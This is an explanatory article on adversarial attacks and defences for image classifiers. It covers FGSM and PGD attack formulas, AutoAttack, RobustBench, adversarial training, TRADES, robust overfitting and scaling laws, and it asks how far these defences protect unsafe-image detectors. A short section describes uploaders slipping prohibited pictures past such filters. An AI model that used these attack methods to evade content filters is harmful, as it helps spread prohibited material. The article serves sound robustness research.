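# Defences against adversarial examples in image classification, and how far they protect other image models and unsafe-image detectors

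## Adversarial examples, threat models and robust accuracy

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although a person would judge it as before. In image classification, where a model assigns each picture to one category from a fixed list, the alteration can be too small to see. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, counted more than 11,354 references on adversarial machine learning between 2021 and July 2024.

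The two main types of defence for image classifiers are adversarial training and certified robustness. Adversarial training trains the model on adversarial examples computed against it as it learns. Certified robustness provides a proof that no change below a stated size can alter the model's answer. Researchers developed both largely on pictures of everyday things such as cats, trucks and aeroplanes. It is much less clear how far they protect other image models that attackers can target, including unsafe-image detectors, which decide whether a picture shows prohibited sexual, violent or hateful content.

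Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" for deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make AlexNet, a network trained on a large collection of photographs, output a category of their choosing. When they did this for a random selection of photographs, the altered pictures looked unchanged, but AlexNet labelled all of them as ostriches.

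Small changes chosen to fool a classifier can do more damage than much larger random noise. In a comparison on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, random noise with a standard deviation of 1, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, left the digits hardly readable, but a classifier still got 51% of them right. Changes chosen against the classifier, about a sixteenth as large, reduced its accuracy to 0%.

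### What a classifier computes

An image classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, x. Each pixel of a colour image has three numbers, for red, green and blue, which researchers usually rescale from the range 0–255 to 0–1. The classifier is a function f that takes x and returns one score for each class. It predicts the class with the highest score.

Training adjusts the model's weights, θ, to lower a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that is high when the model gives the correct class y of image x a low probability. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of that probability. An attacker instead holds the weights fixed and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. This gradient shows, for every pixel value at once, whether a small increase or decrease would raise the loss.

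In the notation of Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, a change δ to the image x is a successful adversarial perturbation when two conditions hold:

argmax f(x + δ) ≠ y  and  δ ∈ Δ

The left-hand condition holds when the top-scoring class is no longer the right one. Δ is the set of changes the attacker may make, and researchers try to choose it so that y remains the true label of every permitted version of the picture. Otherwise the attacker could paint a dog over the cat, and the classifier would be marked wrong for correctly answering "dog".

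### Why tiny changes add up

A classifier with two inputs shows how adversarial examples work. Its weights are (2, −1), and it answers "cat" when the weighted sum is positive and "dog" when it is negative. The input (0.6, 0.4) scores 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.4 = 0.8, so the answer is "cat". An attacker who can change each input by at most ε = 0.3 lowers the score most by decreasing the first input, which has a positive weight, and increasing the second, which has a negative weight. The input becomes (0.3, 0.7) and the score becomes 2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.7 = −0.1, so the answer changes to "dog". The score falls by 0.3 × (2 + 1) = 0.9, which is ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values.

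A change of 0.3 is visible, but photographs have far more than two inputs. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that if there are n inputs and the average weight has magnitude m, the worst shift is εmn. This shift grows with n, even though no single input changes by more than ε.

A 224 × 224 pixel image, a common size for classifiers, contains 150,528 numbers. If every weight has magnitude 0.001 and ε is 4/255, or about 0.016, changing one number by ε moves the score by less than 0.00002, but an attacker who changes all of them in the right directions can move it by about 2.4. Random noise does little harm because its effects mostly cancel. If the direction of each change were chosen by coin toss, the score would typically shift by about 0.006, nearly 400 times less.

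Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea on logistic regression, a linear model, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% on digits altered at ε = 0.25. That bound is large, but people can still read the altered digits easily because nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank paper. They argued that deep networks, though not linear overall, behave linearly enough for small pixel changes to add up and fool them too.

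Gorton and Lewis (2025) say that no explanation of adversarial examples is widely accepted yet, and they propose another in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. Networks appear to store more features than they have neurons, so the features overlap. In their account, an attacker can change many overlapping features slightly to produce a large false signal in another. Here too, many small contributions add up, but they come from internal features instead of pixels. In small artificial models, the researchers found that more overlap meant less robustness and that training for robustness reduced the overlap. On a real network, ResNet18, they could test only how robustness affected overlap, and only with an indirect measure.

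### Threat models

A claim that a model is robust can be checked only if it comes with a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask for a threat model with every defence, because without one, either no experiment could refute the claim or almost any experiment would.

In an untargeted attack, the attacker's goal is to make the model give any wrong answer. In a targeted attack, the goal is to make it output one particular wrong class, y\*, which *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) writes as C(x′) = y\*, where C is the classifier's decision and x′ is the altered image. In some settings, only one direction of error matters. For example, someone spreading malware wants a malicious program to be classified as harmless, and has no use for a harmless program being classified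 as malicious.

Most work on images limits the attacker's capabilities with a norm bound, written ε, which is the largest change allowed. Two norms are common. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an ℓ∞ bound lets the attacker alter every value in the image by up to ε. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an ℓ2 bound lets the attacker change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly.

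Whether an attack succeeds can depend on the norm. In the two-input example, an ℓ∞ bound of 0.3 was enough to change the answer. With an ℓ2 bound of 0.3, the best attack moves the input in the direction opposite to the weights and lowers the score by 0.3 × √5, or about 0.67. The score stays positive at 0.13, so the answer does not change. Of the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 bounds commonly used on images, neither is stricter in every case. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values. Changing all of them by 8/255, a common ℓ∞ bound, gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the usual ℓ2 bound of 0.5. Yet that ℓ2 bound permits changing one value by half its range, which the ℓ∞ bound forbids. Carlini and colleagues therefore insist that an attack breaks a defence only if it stays within the threat model the defence stated. An attack outside it may still show that the defence gives little protection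 in practice.

Some researchers defend the use of norm bounds while acknowledging that they match real threats poorly. They argue that the bounds are exact enough to work with, and that a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom. Robustness inside the bound is necessary for security but far from sufficient.

Knowledge comes in three levels, which NIST defines roughly as follows:

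- In a white-box attack the attacker knows everything about the system, including any defence added to it.
- In a grey-box attack the attacker knows part, for instance the model's architecture without its weights.
- In a black-box attack the attacker knows little or nothing about the internals and can at most submit inputs and read the outputs.

NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical, yet researchers mostly test in the white-box setting. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) explains that full access allows the strongest attacks and so the most accurate measurement. Another reason is Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows how it works. Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep a small secret only if it is easy to replace and impossible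 to extract by querying the model. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet both conditions. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a convincing threat model gives the attacker at least knowledge of the architecture and training algorithm, and the ability to query the model.

Attacks can be much more effective when the attacker knows more about the network. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network to resist attack, then tested it on images altered by the same method using three different networks. The network classified 50.0% of the images correctly when the changes were computed on the network itself, and 64.2% when they were computed on an independently trained copy. With a copy that had received only ordinary training, the figure was 86.0%, close to the 87.3% on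 unaltered images, so that test alone would have made the network seem almost immune to attack.

### One gradient step, then many

Goodfellow and colleagues turned their linear argument into an attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel value by the full ε in that direction. On the two-input classifier, this gives the change (−0.3, +0.3) found by hand above. FGSM finds the worst ℓ∞ change within the bound for any linear two-class model, but not necessarily for a deep network, because the gradient can change between the original image and the edge of the bound.

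Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and looks again after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which returns the image to the permitted set. For an ℓ∞ bound the procedure runs like this:

1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel value by α in the direction that raises the loss.
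4. Pull any value that has strayed more than ε from the original back to that limit, and keep all values between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat for a fixed number of steps.

For an ℓ2 bound, the step follows the gradient itself instead of its signs, and the projection shrinks the total change to length ε if it is longer than that.

The loss of a deep network has many separate peaks, so Mądry and colleagues tested whether PGD gets stuck at low ones. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The peaks it reached were far apart but almost equal in height. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. This has held up fairly well for their own network but badly for some others.

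### Why robust accuracy is an upper bound

Two percentages summarise most results in the field. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and norm bound. An image that the model misclassifies without an attack counts as a failure in both, so robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.

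A classifier's true robust accuracy is the share of images for which no permitted change causes an error. An attack that succeeds on an image has found such a change, but one that fails may have missed a change that a better search would find. Robust accuracy measured under an attack is therefore an upper bound on the true figure. Stronger attacks can tighten this bound. For example, the same CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps.

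Random testing can easily miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues note that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, and an attacker does not choose inputs at random. Calculating robust accuracy exactly is also impractical. Croce and colleagues point out that it is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, meaning that no efficient general method is known. Certified accuracy, the share of images with a proof that no change within the bound alters a correct answer, is a lower bound on robust accuracy. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound, so the true value lies between the two.

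### AutoAttack

Measured robust accuracy depends on the attack, so testing a defence with a weak attack can produce a flattering result, even unintentionally. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attributed PGD's failures to its fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. They also blamed the habit of relying on one kind of attack. To remove the evaluator's discretion, they proposed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning.

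APGD-CE is PGD with the cross-entropy loss and an automatic step size. It starts with a step size of 2ε and checks its progress at set iterations. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the highest loss so far has stopped rising, it halves the step size and resumes from the image with the highest loss.

Targeted APGD-DLR keeps this scheme but changes the loss, because cross-entropy is sensitive to the scale of a model's scores. Multiplying all the scores by a thousand leaves every prediction unchanged, but it pushes the probability of the top class so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, and PGD has no direction to step in. The difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss avoids this by dividing the gap between the scores of the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so that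 any rescaling cancels out. The targeted version adapts this formula and targets each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn.

FAB searches for the smallest change that alters the predicted class, while PGD searches for the highest loss within a fixed bound. Square Attack is a black-box method that tries random changes and keeps those that help the attack, using up to 5,000 queries. Because it doesn't use gradients, it can help reveal gradient masking, in which a defence hides or distorts the gradients without making the model robust.

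A model passes on an image only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein applied this test to 49 models from published defences and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models, but only from 47.04% to 44.04% for a CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues. Using varied attacks mattered a great deal. One model kept 89.48% under APGD-CE and 35.82% under Square Attack, but 0.00% under the full set. Targeted APGD-DLR was the most dependable attack, staying within 12 points of the best single attack on every model, while APGD-CE was as much as 89 points behind.

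Croce and Hein offer AutoAttack as a minimum test, and the upper bound it gives on robust accuracy can be loose. On one CIFAR-10 model, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 18.50%. Croce and colleagues then reduced it to 7.40% by restarting Square Attack 30 times instead of running it once. A serious evaluation therefore adds an adaptive attack designed for the defence under test.

### CIFAR-10, ImageNet and RobustBench

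Most of the numbers come from two sets of labelled images, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has small colour images, 32 × 32 pixels, in ten classes such as ships, frogs and lorries, with 10,000 images set aside for testing. Its usual ℓ∞ bound is 8/255, so each colour value may change by up to 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. ImageNet has larger photographs in a thousand classes, and its usual bound is 4/255. Researchers chose these bounds so that no permitted change should alter an image's true label.

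Ordinary models have no resistance to attacks at these bounds. Croce and colleagues list an undefended CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy. They also list an undefended ImageNet network, tested on 5,000 images, with 76.52% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy.

Both come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models meant to separate real progress from overestimated robustness. It runs AutoAttack on every entry in the white-box setting, at the same bounds and independently of the people who submitted the model. To keep the comparison meaningful, it excludes models whose gradients are generally zero, whose output involves randomness, or which solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an image. Croce and colleagues argue that such defences often make standard attacks fail without improving robustness much. They concede that the rules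 may bias the leaderboard, since they also exclude any sound defences of these types.

RobustBench's organisers also invite outsiders to attack the listed models, and the site reports the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for each one. AutoAttack flags results that look unreliable. One sign is a black-box attack that beats the white-box ones, which should not happen because an attacker who knows more can always ignore the extra knowledge. RobustBench has become the standard reference, though *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) questions whether it should be.

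### Where unsafe-image detectors come in

An unsafe-image detector decides whether a picture shows content that a service prohibits, so that the service can block it or send it to a human reviewer. Carlini and colleagues list getting an indecent picture past such a filter among the real aims an attacker might have. This aim is more plausible than some others on their list, such as making self-driving cars misread road signs, which they doubt would earn anyone much money. A person who wants to share a banned picture gains directly when the filter fails, and cares only whether the unsafe picture passes as safe. The change to the picture can also be visible. Carlini and colleagues observe that altered malware need not resemble the original as long as it still functions. Similarly, a banned picture must still show the prohibited content, but the uploader may not mind a visible border or colour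 cast. Robust accuracy measured on frogs and lorries at 8/255 applies to a more constrained attacker and different categories, so whether the protection extends to these filters has to be tested on the filters themselves.

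## Adversarial training

Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on FGSM examples in 2014, and most of today's adversarial training methods build on the version that Mądry and colleagues published in 2017. The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with adversarial training rose from 44.04% in 2018 to 73.71% in 2024, and much of the gain came from training on far more images.

### The min-max objective

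Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the loss L(θ, x, y) low on average over the training images. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each image with the highest loss an attacker could cause within the norm bound:

min over θ of E[ max over δ ∈ Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E is the average over images x and their labels y, and Δ is again the set of permitted changes. In the inner maximisation, the attacker looks for the change that raises the loss on an image the most, while in the outer minimisation the trainer looks for weights that keep the loss low even after that change. Statisticians have studied problems of this form since Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and 1940s.

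With cross-entropy, a loss below about 0.69 means the model gives the correct class a probability above one half. If the true inner maximum for an image is below that value, no permitted change can fool the model on it. However, PGD may not find this maximum, so the loss it finds is only a lower bound on the worst case. A low training loss therefore does not prove that the finished model is robust, and researchers still have to attack it to estimate its robust accuracy.

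### One training step

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255 and seven PGD steps of size 2/255. One step of training runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of labelled training images.
2. Add a random change within the bound to each image.
3. Hold the weights fixed and run seven PGD steps on each image to raise its loss.
4. Compute the loss on the altered images, using the original labels, and the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights.
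5. Move the weights a small distance against the gradient.

The next time an image comes up, the weights have changed, so the trainer attacks it afresh from a new random start.

For the two-input classifier with weights (2, −1), the worst change at ε = 0.3 turns the cat at (0.6, 0.4) into (0.3, 0.7), which scores −0.1. If the classifier converts scores to probabilities with the usual logistic function, it gives "dog" a probability of about 52%. The update multiplies the changed input by this probability of the wrong answer and by the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, then adds the result to the weights. With a learning rate of 0.5, the weights become about (2.08, −0.82). The worst score an attacker can force on this cat rises from −0.1 to 0.05, so the classifier now labels it "cat" under every permitted change.

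An ordinary training step on the unaltered cat, with the same learning rate, gives weights of about (2.09, −0.94), and the attacker can still force a score of −0.03. The sum of the weights' absolute values determines how far the attacker can move the score. The adversarial step reduces this sum from 3 to 2.90, while the ordinary step increases it to 3.03.

Training on the altered images might not lower the worst-case loss, because changing the weights also changes which alteration is worst. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, shows that it does for smooth functions, because the gradient computed at the worst input is also a gradient of the worst-case loss. Real networks contain components that are not smooth, and PGD finds the worst input only approximately, so the theorem does not strictly apply. Mądry and colleagues instead relied on observing that the loss on attacked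 images fell steadily during training.

Adversarial training also needs a strong enough inner attack. When Mądry and colleagues trained with single-step FGSM at large bounds, the networks learned to recognise the narrow set of changes that FGSM makes, and had no resistance to PGD. The network must also be large enough. A robust classifier has to separate the whole box of permitted changes around each training image, which can require a much more complicated boundary than separating the images alone. Some small networks that could learn the ordinary task assigned every image to the same class when trained with PGD.

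### What the inner attack costs

A forward pass computes the model's output and a backward pass computes gradients. Ordinary training needs one of each per step, and seven-step PGD adds seven more of each. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) counts a backward pass to the image alone as about one forward pass, and a backward pass to the weights as about two. On this count, an ordinary training step takes as much computation as 3 forward passes, and a step with seven-step PGD takes as much as 17, nearly six times more computation than ordinary training.

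The training method behind most recent high scores takes more computation. Its ten PGD steps take as much as 20 forward passes, and getting the model's output on the clean image takes one more. Its loss compares the clean and altered images, which takes another two forward passes and a backward pass equivalent to four. The total is equivalent to 27 forward passes, nine times the computation of an ordinary training step.

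Researchers have tried to avoid this by making one-step attacks work for training. RobustBench lists *Fast is better than free* (2020), which uses a version of FGSM training on a fairly small network, at 43.21%, close to Mądry and colleagues' 44.04%. But one-step training can fail through catastrophic overfitting, in which the network suddenly loses its resistance to PGD.

### TRADES

In the min-max objective, one loss has to produce both correct answers and stable ones. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, separated these aims. They began from an identity:

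robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of unaltered images that the model gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that a permitted change can move across a nearby decision boundary. Their main CIFAR-10 model got 15.08% of clean images wrong. Under 20-step PGD it got 43.39% wrong, so its boundary error under that attack was 28.31%.

Their training method, TRADES, has one term for each kind of error:

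L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′))

Here x′ ranges over the permitted versions of x. The accuracy term, L(f(x), y), is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The stability term compares the model's outputs on the clean and altered images, and is high when the attacker can make them differ greatly. Minimising the stability term pushes the decision boundary away from the training images. In practice, the comparison uses the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, as in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020).

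The inner attack, PGD, now increases the difference between the two outputs, whatever the correct label is. At the clean image, both this difference and its gradient are zero, so PGD would have no direction to move in. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a tiny amount of random noise to the image before the first step.

The factor 1/λ, which many later papers call β, sets the weight given to stability. Raising it from 0.1 to 5 in a small network on CIFAR-10 increased accuracy under PGD from 26.53% to 50.64% but lowered clean accuracy from 91.31% to 81.72%. With a larger network and a factor of 6, Zhang and colleagues reached 56.61% under 20-step PGD, compared with 47.04% for Mądry and colleagues' model under the same attack. An entry based on TRADES also won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 submissions, in which the organisers measured how large a change attackers needed to fool each model.

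AutoAttack later reduced TRADES's accuracy from 56.61% to 53.08%, still 9 points above the earlier model. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, reports later findings that TRADES can cause gradient masking under some training settings, so a high score under PGD alone is weak evidence that a new TRADES variant is robust.

### Robust overfitting

Much of TRADES's apparent lead came from when its developers stopped training. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment and measured robust accuracy on test images throughout training. After 100 epochs (passes through the training set) they lowered the learning rate, as is usual, and robust accuracy soon peaked at 56.8%. The loss on attacked training images kept falling after that, but robust accuracy on test images dropped to 48.6% by the end of training.

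Rice and colleagues found that robust accuracy on test images can peak and then fall as adversarial training continues, which they called robust overfitting. This surprised researchers because ordinary deep networks usually keep improving on test images, or at least do not get worse, when training continues. Robust overfitting appeared on all four datasets they tried and under both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 bounds. The largest drops were on ImageNet, where robust accuracy at ℓ∞ 4/255 peaked at 37.3% and ended at 14.5%.

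With early stopping, which means keeping the weights from when accuracy under attack peaked, plain PGD training reached 56.8% under PGD, about the same as the 56.6% Zhang and colleagues had reported for TRADES. TRADES also needed early stopping, and its accuracy dropped to 49.4% when Rice and colleagues trained it to the end. They chose the best weights using the test images, which slightly inflates the results for both methods. Later researchers usually set aside some training images for this choice. On RobustBench, their early-stopped model scores 53.42% under AutoAttack, slightly higher than TRADES, but it uses a network twice as wide.

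Rice and colleagues also tried smaller and larger networks, smoother learning-rate schedules, penalties on large weights, and ways of cutting up or blending the training images. None of these alone beat early stopping. Adding unlabelled images sometimes did, although the results varied widely from one epoch to the next.

The cause of robust overfitting is still unclear. Shi, Liu and Cao (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, proved that a large enough network can fit the attacked training images almost perfectly and still do well on attacked test images, provided that the classes are well separated and the bound is suitable. Such a fit therefore need not be harmful, but the proof does not show that training will find such a network. They also found that some gap between robust accuracy on training and test images is unavoidable.

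A common remedy for overfitting is to average the weights over the course of training. In *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) blend the old and new weights after every epoch and continue training from the blend. They give the old weights more influence as training goes on, so the decision boundary moves less late in training, when overfitting sets in.

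### Why robustness takes more data

A network that fits attacked training images but fails on attacked test images may have seen too few examples. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that even in a simple statistical model of data, a learner can need far more examples to classify attacked inputs correctly than to classify unaltered ones, whatever training method or type of network it uses. They found a similar gap in experiments on standard image datasets.

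Labelled images are expensive, but Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) showed in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* that much of the extra data needs no labels. Like Zhang and colleagues, they split robust error into an accuracy part and a stability part. Unlabelled images can train the stability part, because checking whether a model gives the same answer before and after an attack does not require knowing the right answer.

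*Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) tested how much robustness is lost when most training images have no labels. The method used 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and treated the rest as unlabelled. Adding the unlabelled images raised robust accuracy by 21.7 points, more than 95% of the gain from the same number of labelled images. The method also worked with images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large uncurated collection.

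Self-training is a simple way to use unlabelled images. The researcher first trains an ordinary classifier on the labelled images, uses it to guess labels for the unlabelled ones, and then runs adversarial training on both sets. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier labels about 95% of test images correctly, so most of the guesses should be correct if the new images resemble CIFAR-10.

### From 44% to 74% on CIFAR-10

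The RobustBench scores below show how these ideas raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The ℓ∞ bound is 8/255 for every model except TRADES, which was tested at a slightly smaller bound of 0.031. Each score is the lowest robust accuracy known for that model, from AutoAttack or a stronger attack. The networks are WideResNets, a standard design, and the two numbers in each name give the network's depth and width.

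| Year | Main change | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | PGD adversarial training | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Unlabelled images | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Larger network, improved training | WideResNet-70-16 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | 50 million generated images | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
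| 2024 | 300 million generated images | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reached the 59.53% with a slightly shallower network than the TRADES model, so the extra images explain the gain better than network size does.

The next jump, to 65.87%, came from *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), and only about half of it was due to a larger model. With the same WideResNet-28-10 network as the 2019 entry and extra images, the paper's training recipe reached 62.76%. Moving to WideResNet-70-16, which is deeper and wider, added another 3.1 points. The extra images mattered more than the recipe or the network size, as the larger network reached only 57.14% without them.

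Researchers then replaced collected images with generated ones, mostly from diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into a realistic picture by removing the noise in small steps. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) trained WideResNet-70-16 on 100 million generated images and reached 66.10%. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) reached 70.69% with the same network and half as many images. The two runs also used the same batch size and number of epochs, so most of the 4.6-point gain probably came from better pictures. RobustBench does not count generated images as extra data, so it lists these models with those trained on CIFAR-10 alone.

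Bartoldson and colleagues raised the record to 73.71% in 2024. They used three generators, 300 million distinct generated images and a somewhat larger network. Counting repeats, they trained the network on 500 million generated images, along with the original CIFAR-10 photographs. MeanSparse, an add-on to the same network, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but a stronger attack reduced that to 73.10%.

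### Scaling laws

Bartoldson and colleagues chose their settings by first working out how robustness depends on size. They trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated images, in 238 training runs. They also varied the quality of the images, which they measured by Fréchet inception distance (FID), a comparison between the statistics of generated and real pictures. A lower FID is better and 0 is a perfect match. Their main formula for the loss is:

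loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of weights in the network and D is the number of training images. The A term shrinks as the network grows, and the B term shrinks as the dataset grows. E is the loss that remains however large the network and dataset become. B and E depend on image quality. The fitted value of E was 0.56 for images with an FID of 1.76, and 0.48 for hypothetical perfect images. The formula predicted the loss well on two sets of images that the researchers had left out when fitting it.

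With good images, the formula implies that network size (N) and the number of training images (D) should grow at about the same rate as the computing budget increases. By this standard, the 2023 record holder was too large and was trained on too few images. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by training a network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million, using the same computing budget but more images. It scored 71.59%, nearly a percentage point higher than the larger network. Smaller networks also take less computation to run once trained.

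Under the same formula, however, robust accuracy levels off near 90% even with an unlimited supply of perfect images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that humans also score about 90%, and that matching them would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors available in 2024. Their record model used a little over 10²¹ operations, about a billionth as many.

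These are long extrapolations from runs that covered only one type of network and one training method, and the 90% also depends on a separate curve for converting loss to accuracy. A better design or training method could have a different curve. The estimate is more useful as evidence that enlarging the 2024 recipe is an impractical way to solve CIFAR-10 than as a forecast of when someone will solve it.

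### What people see in the attacked images

A ceiling below 100% could come from a flaw in the formula or from images that nobody could classify correctly. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues collected the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that their record model got wrong under AutoAttack. Three team members and GPT-4, a vision-language model, classified the altered versions, and the three people also classified the originals. On average, the people did 25% worse on the altered versions.

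The people classified about 64% of the altered images correctly. Assuming they would also have classified correctly all 7,371 images that the network got right, human accuracy on the attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the ceiling from the scaling laws. On the same assumption, GPT-4 would score 85.31%.

Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the images invalid because the altered picture no longer showed its labelled class clearly enough. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four participants classified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. Most invalid images had become ambiguous, but in 39% of them the network and most participants chose the same wrong class. One attack changed a picture of a horse so much that people no longer classified it as a horse.

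Attacks on ordinary networks rarely make an image's label wrong at such small bounds, because changes that look like noise are enough to fool these networks. Fooling a robust network requires changing features that people also use to classify images. The standard test therefore contains more wrongly labelled images as models get more robust.

The 8/255 bound was supposed to leave the true label unchanged, but some altered images no longer match their original label. A perfect score on this test is therefore neither possible nor desirable, since a model would have to label some images "horse" that no longer look like horses. However, these invalid images explain only about 28% of the network's errors. With them removed, the network scored 79.49% and people an estimated 96.46%, a gap of 17 points.

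The human figures come from only three people, who all worked on the project and did not see the images that the network got right. The attacks targeted the network, so 90.46% does not measure how well people would do against changes designed to fool humans. The number of invalid images would differ for another network or another bound. The evidence that some labels become wrong is strong, since the altered pictures can be inspected directly, but the exact ceiling is uncertain.

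### Vision transformers and results since 2024

WideResNets held the top places on CIFAR-10 for years, and the scaling laws covered only them. Vision transformers divide an image into patches and relate every patch to every other. They usually need more data than WideResNets, and earlier attempts to train robust ones on CIFAR-10 had fallen short. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues used data from a diffusion model and trained vision transformers with TRADES.

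In one comparison, a vision transformer trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set reached 56.85% robust accuracy under 40-step PGD. When 90% of its training images were generated, robust accuracy rose to 73.77% and clean accuracy rose from 77.16% to 94.40%.

Their best model has 302 million weights and reached 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 (74.94% in the paper's detailed results) and 95.76% on clean images. Its accuracy under attack is more than a percentage point above Bartoldson and colleagues' record. It saw a similar total number of images in training, but only 50 million distinct ones, of somewhat lower quality. The type of network explains part of the gain. After 2,000 epochs on the same generated images, a transformer with 85 million weights scored 71.31%, against 70.69% for a WideResNet three times its size. Longer training helped more, raising the larger transformer from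 72.17% at 2,000 epochs to about 74.9% at 10,000.

Wu and colleagues used the final weights instead of stopping early, and even after 10,000 epochs robust accuracy was higher than after shorter runs. This fits the view that robust overfitting comes largely from a shortage of data, though they also changed the network and the optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights. On CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size in a hundred classes, robust accuracy reached only 44.07% at the same bound.

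The transformer result appears to be the highest published for CIFAR-10 at this bound. In April 2026, RobustBench's top CIFAR-10 entries were still from 2024, and the 2026 papers mostly have other aims. In June, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reported gains from an add-on for adversarially trained networks, but tested it on much smaller networks than the top entries use. In July, *VanillaBench* (2026) compared models mainly on lost clean accuracy, and its CIFAR-10 models had robust accuracies between 27% and 64%.

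### AdvXL on ImageNet

Adversarial training takes much more computation on ImageNet's larger photographs. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced AdvXL, a method that reduced the computation enough to train a vision transformer with about a billion weights on about a billion images.

It has two stages. The first takes up most of the training and uses shrunken images and an attack of one PGD step. The second is much shorter and uses full-size images (224 × 224 pixels) and three PGD steps. In a test on a smaller transformer, shrinking the images to 112 × 112 in the first stage cut computation by 75% and lowered robust accuracy under PGD only from 54.5% to 52.5%. Using three PGD steps instead of one in the first stage made no difference to robust accuracy. Without the second stage, the same network reached only 39.3%.

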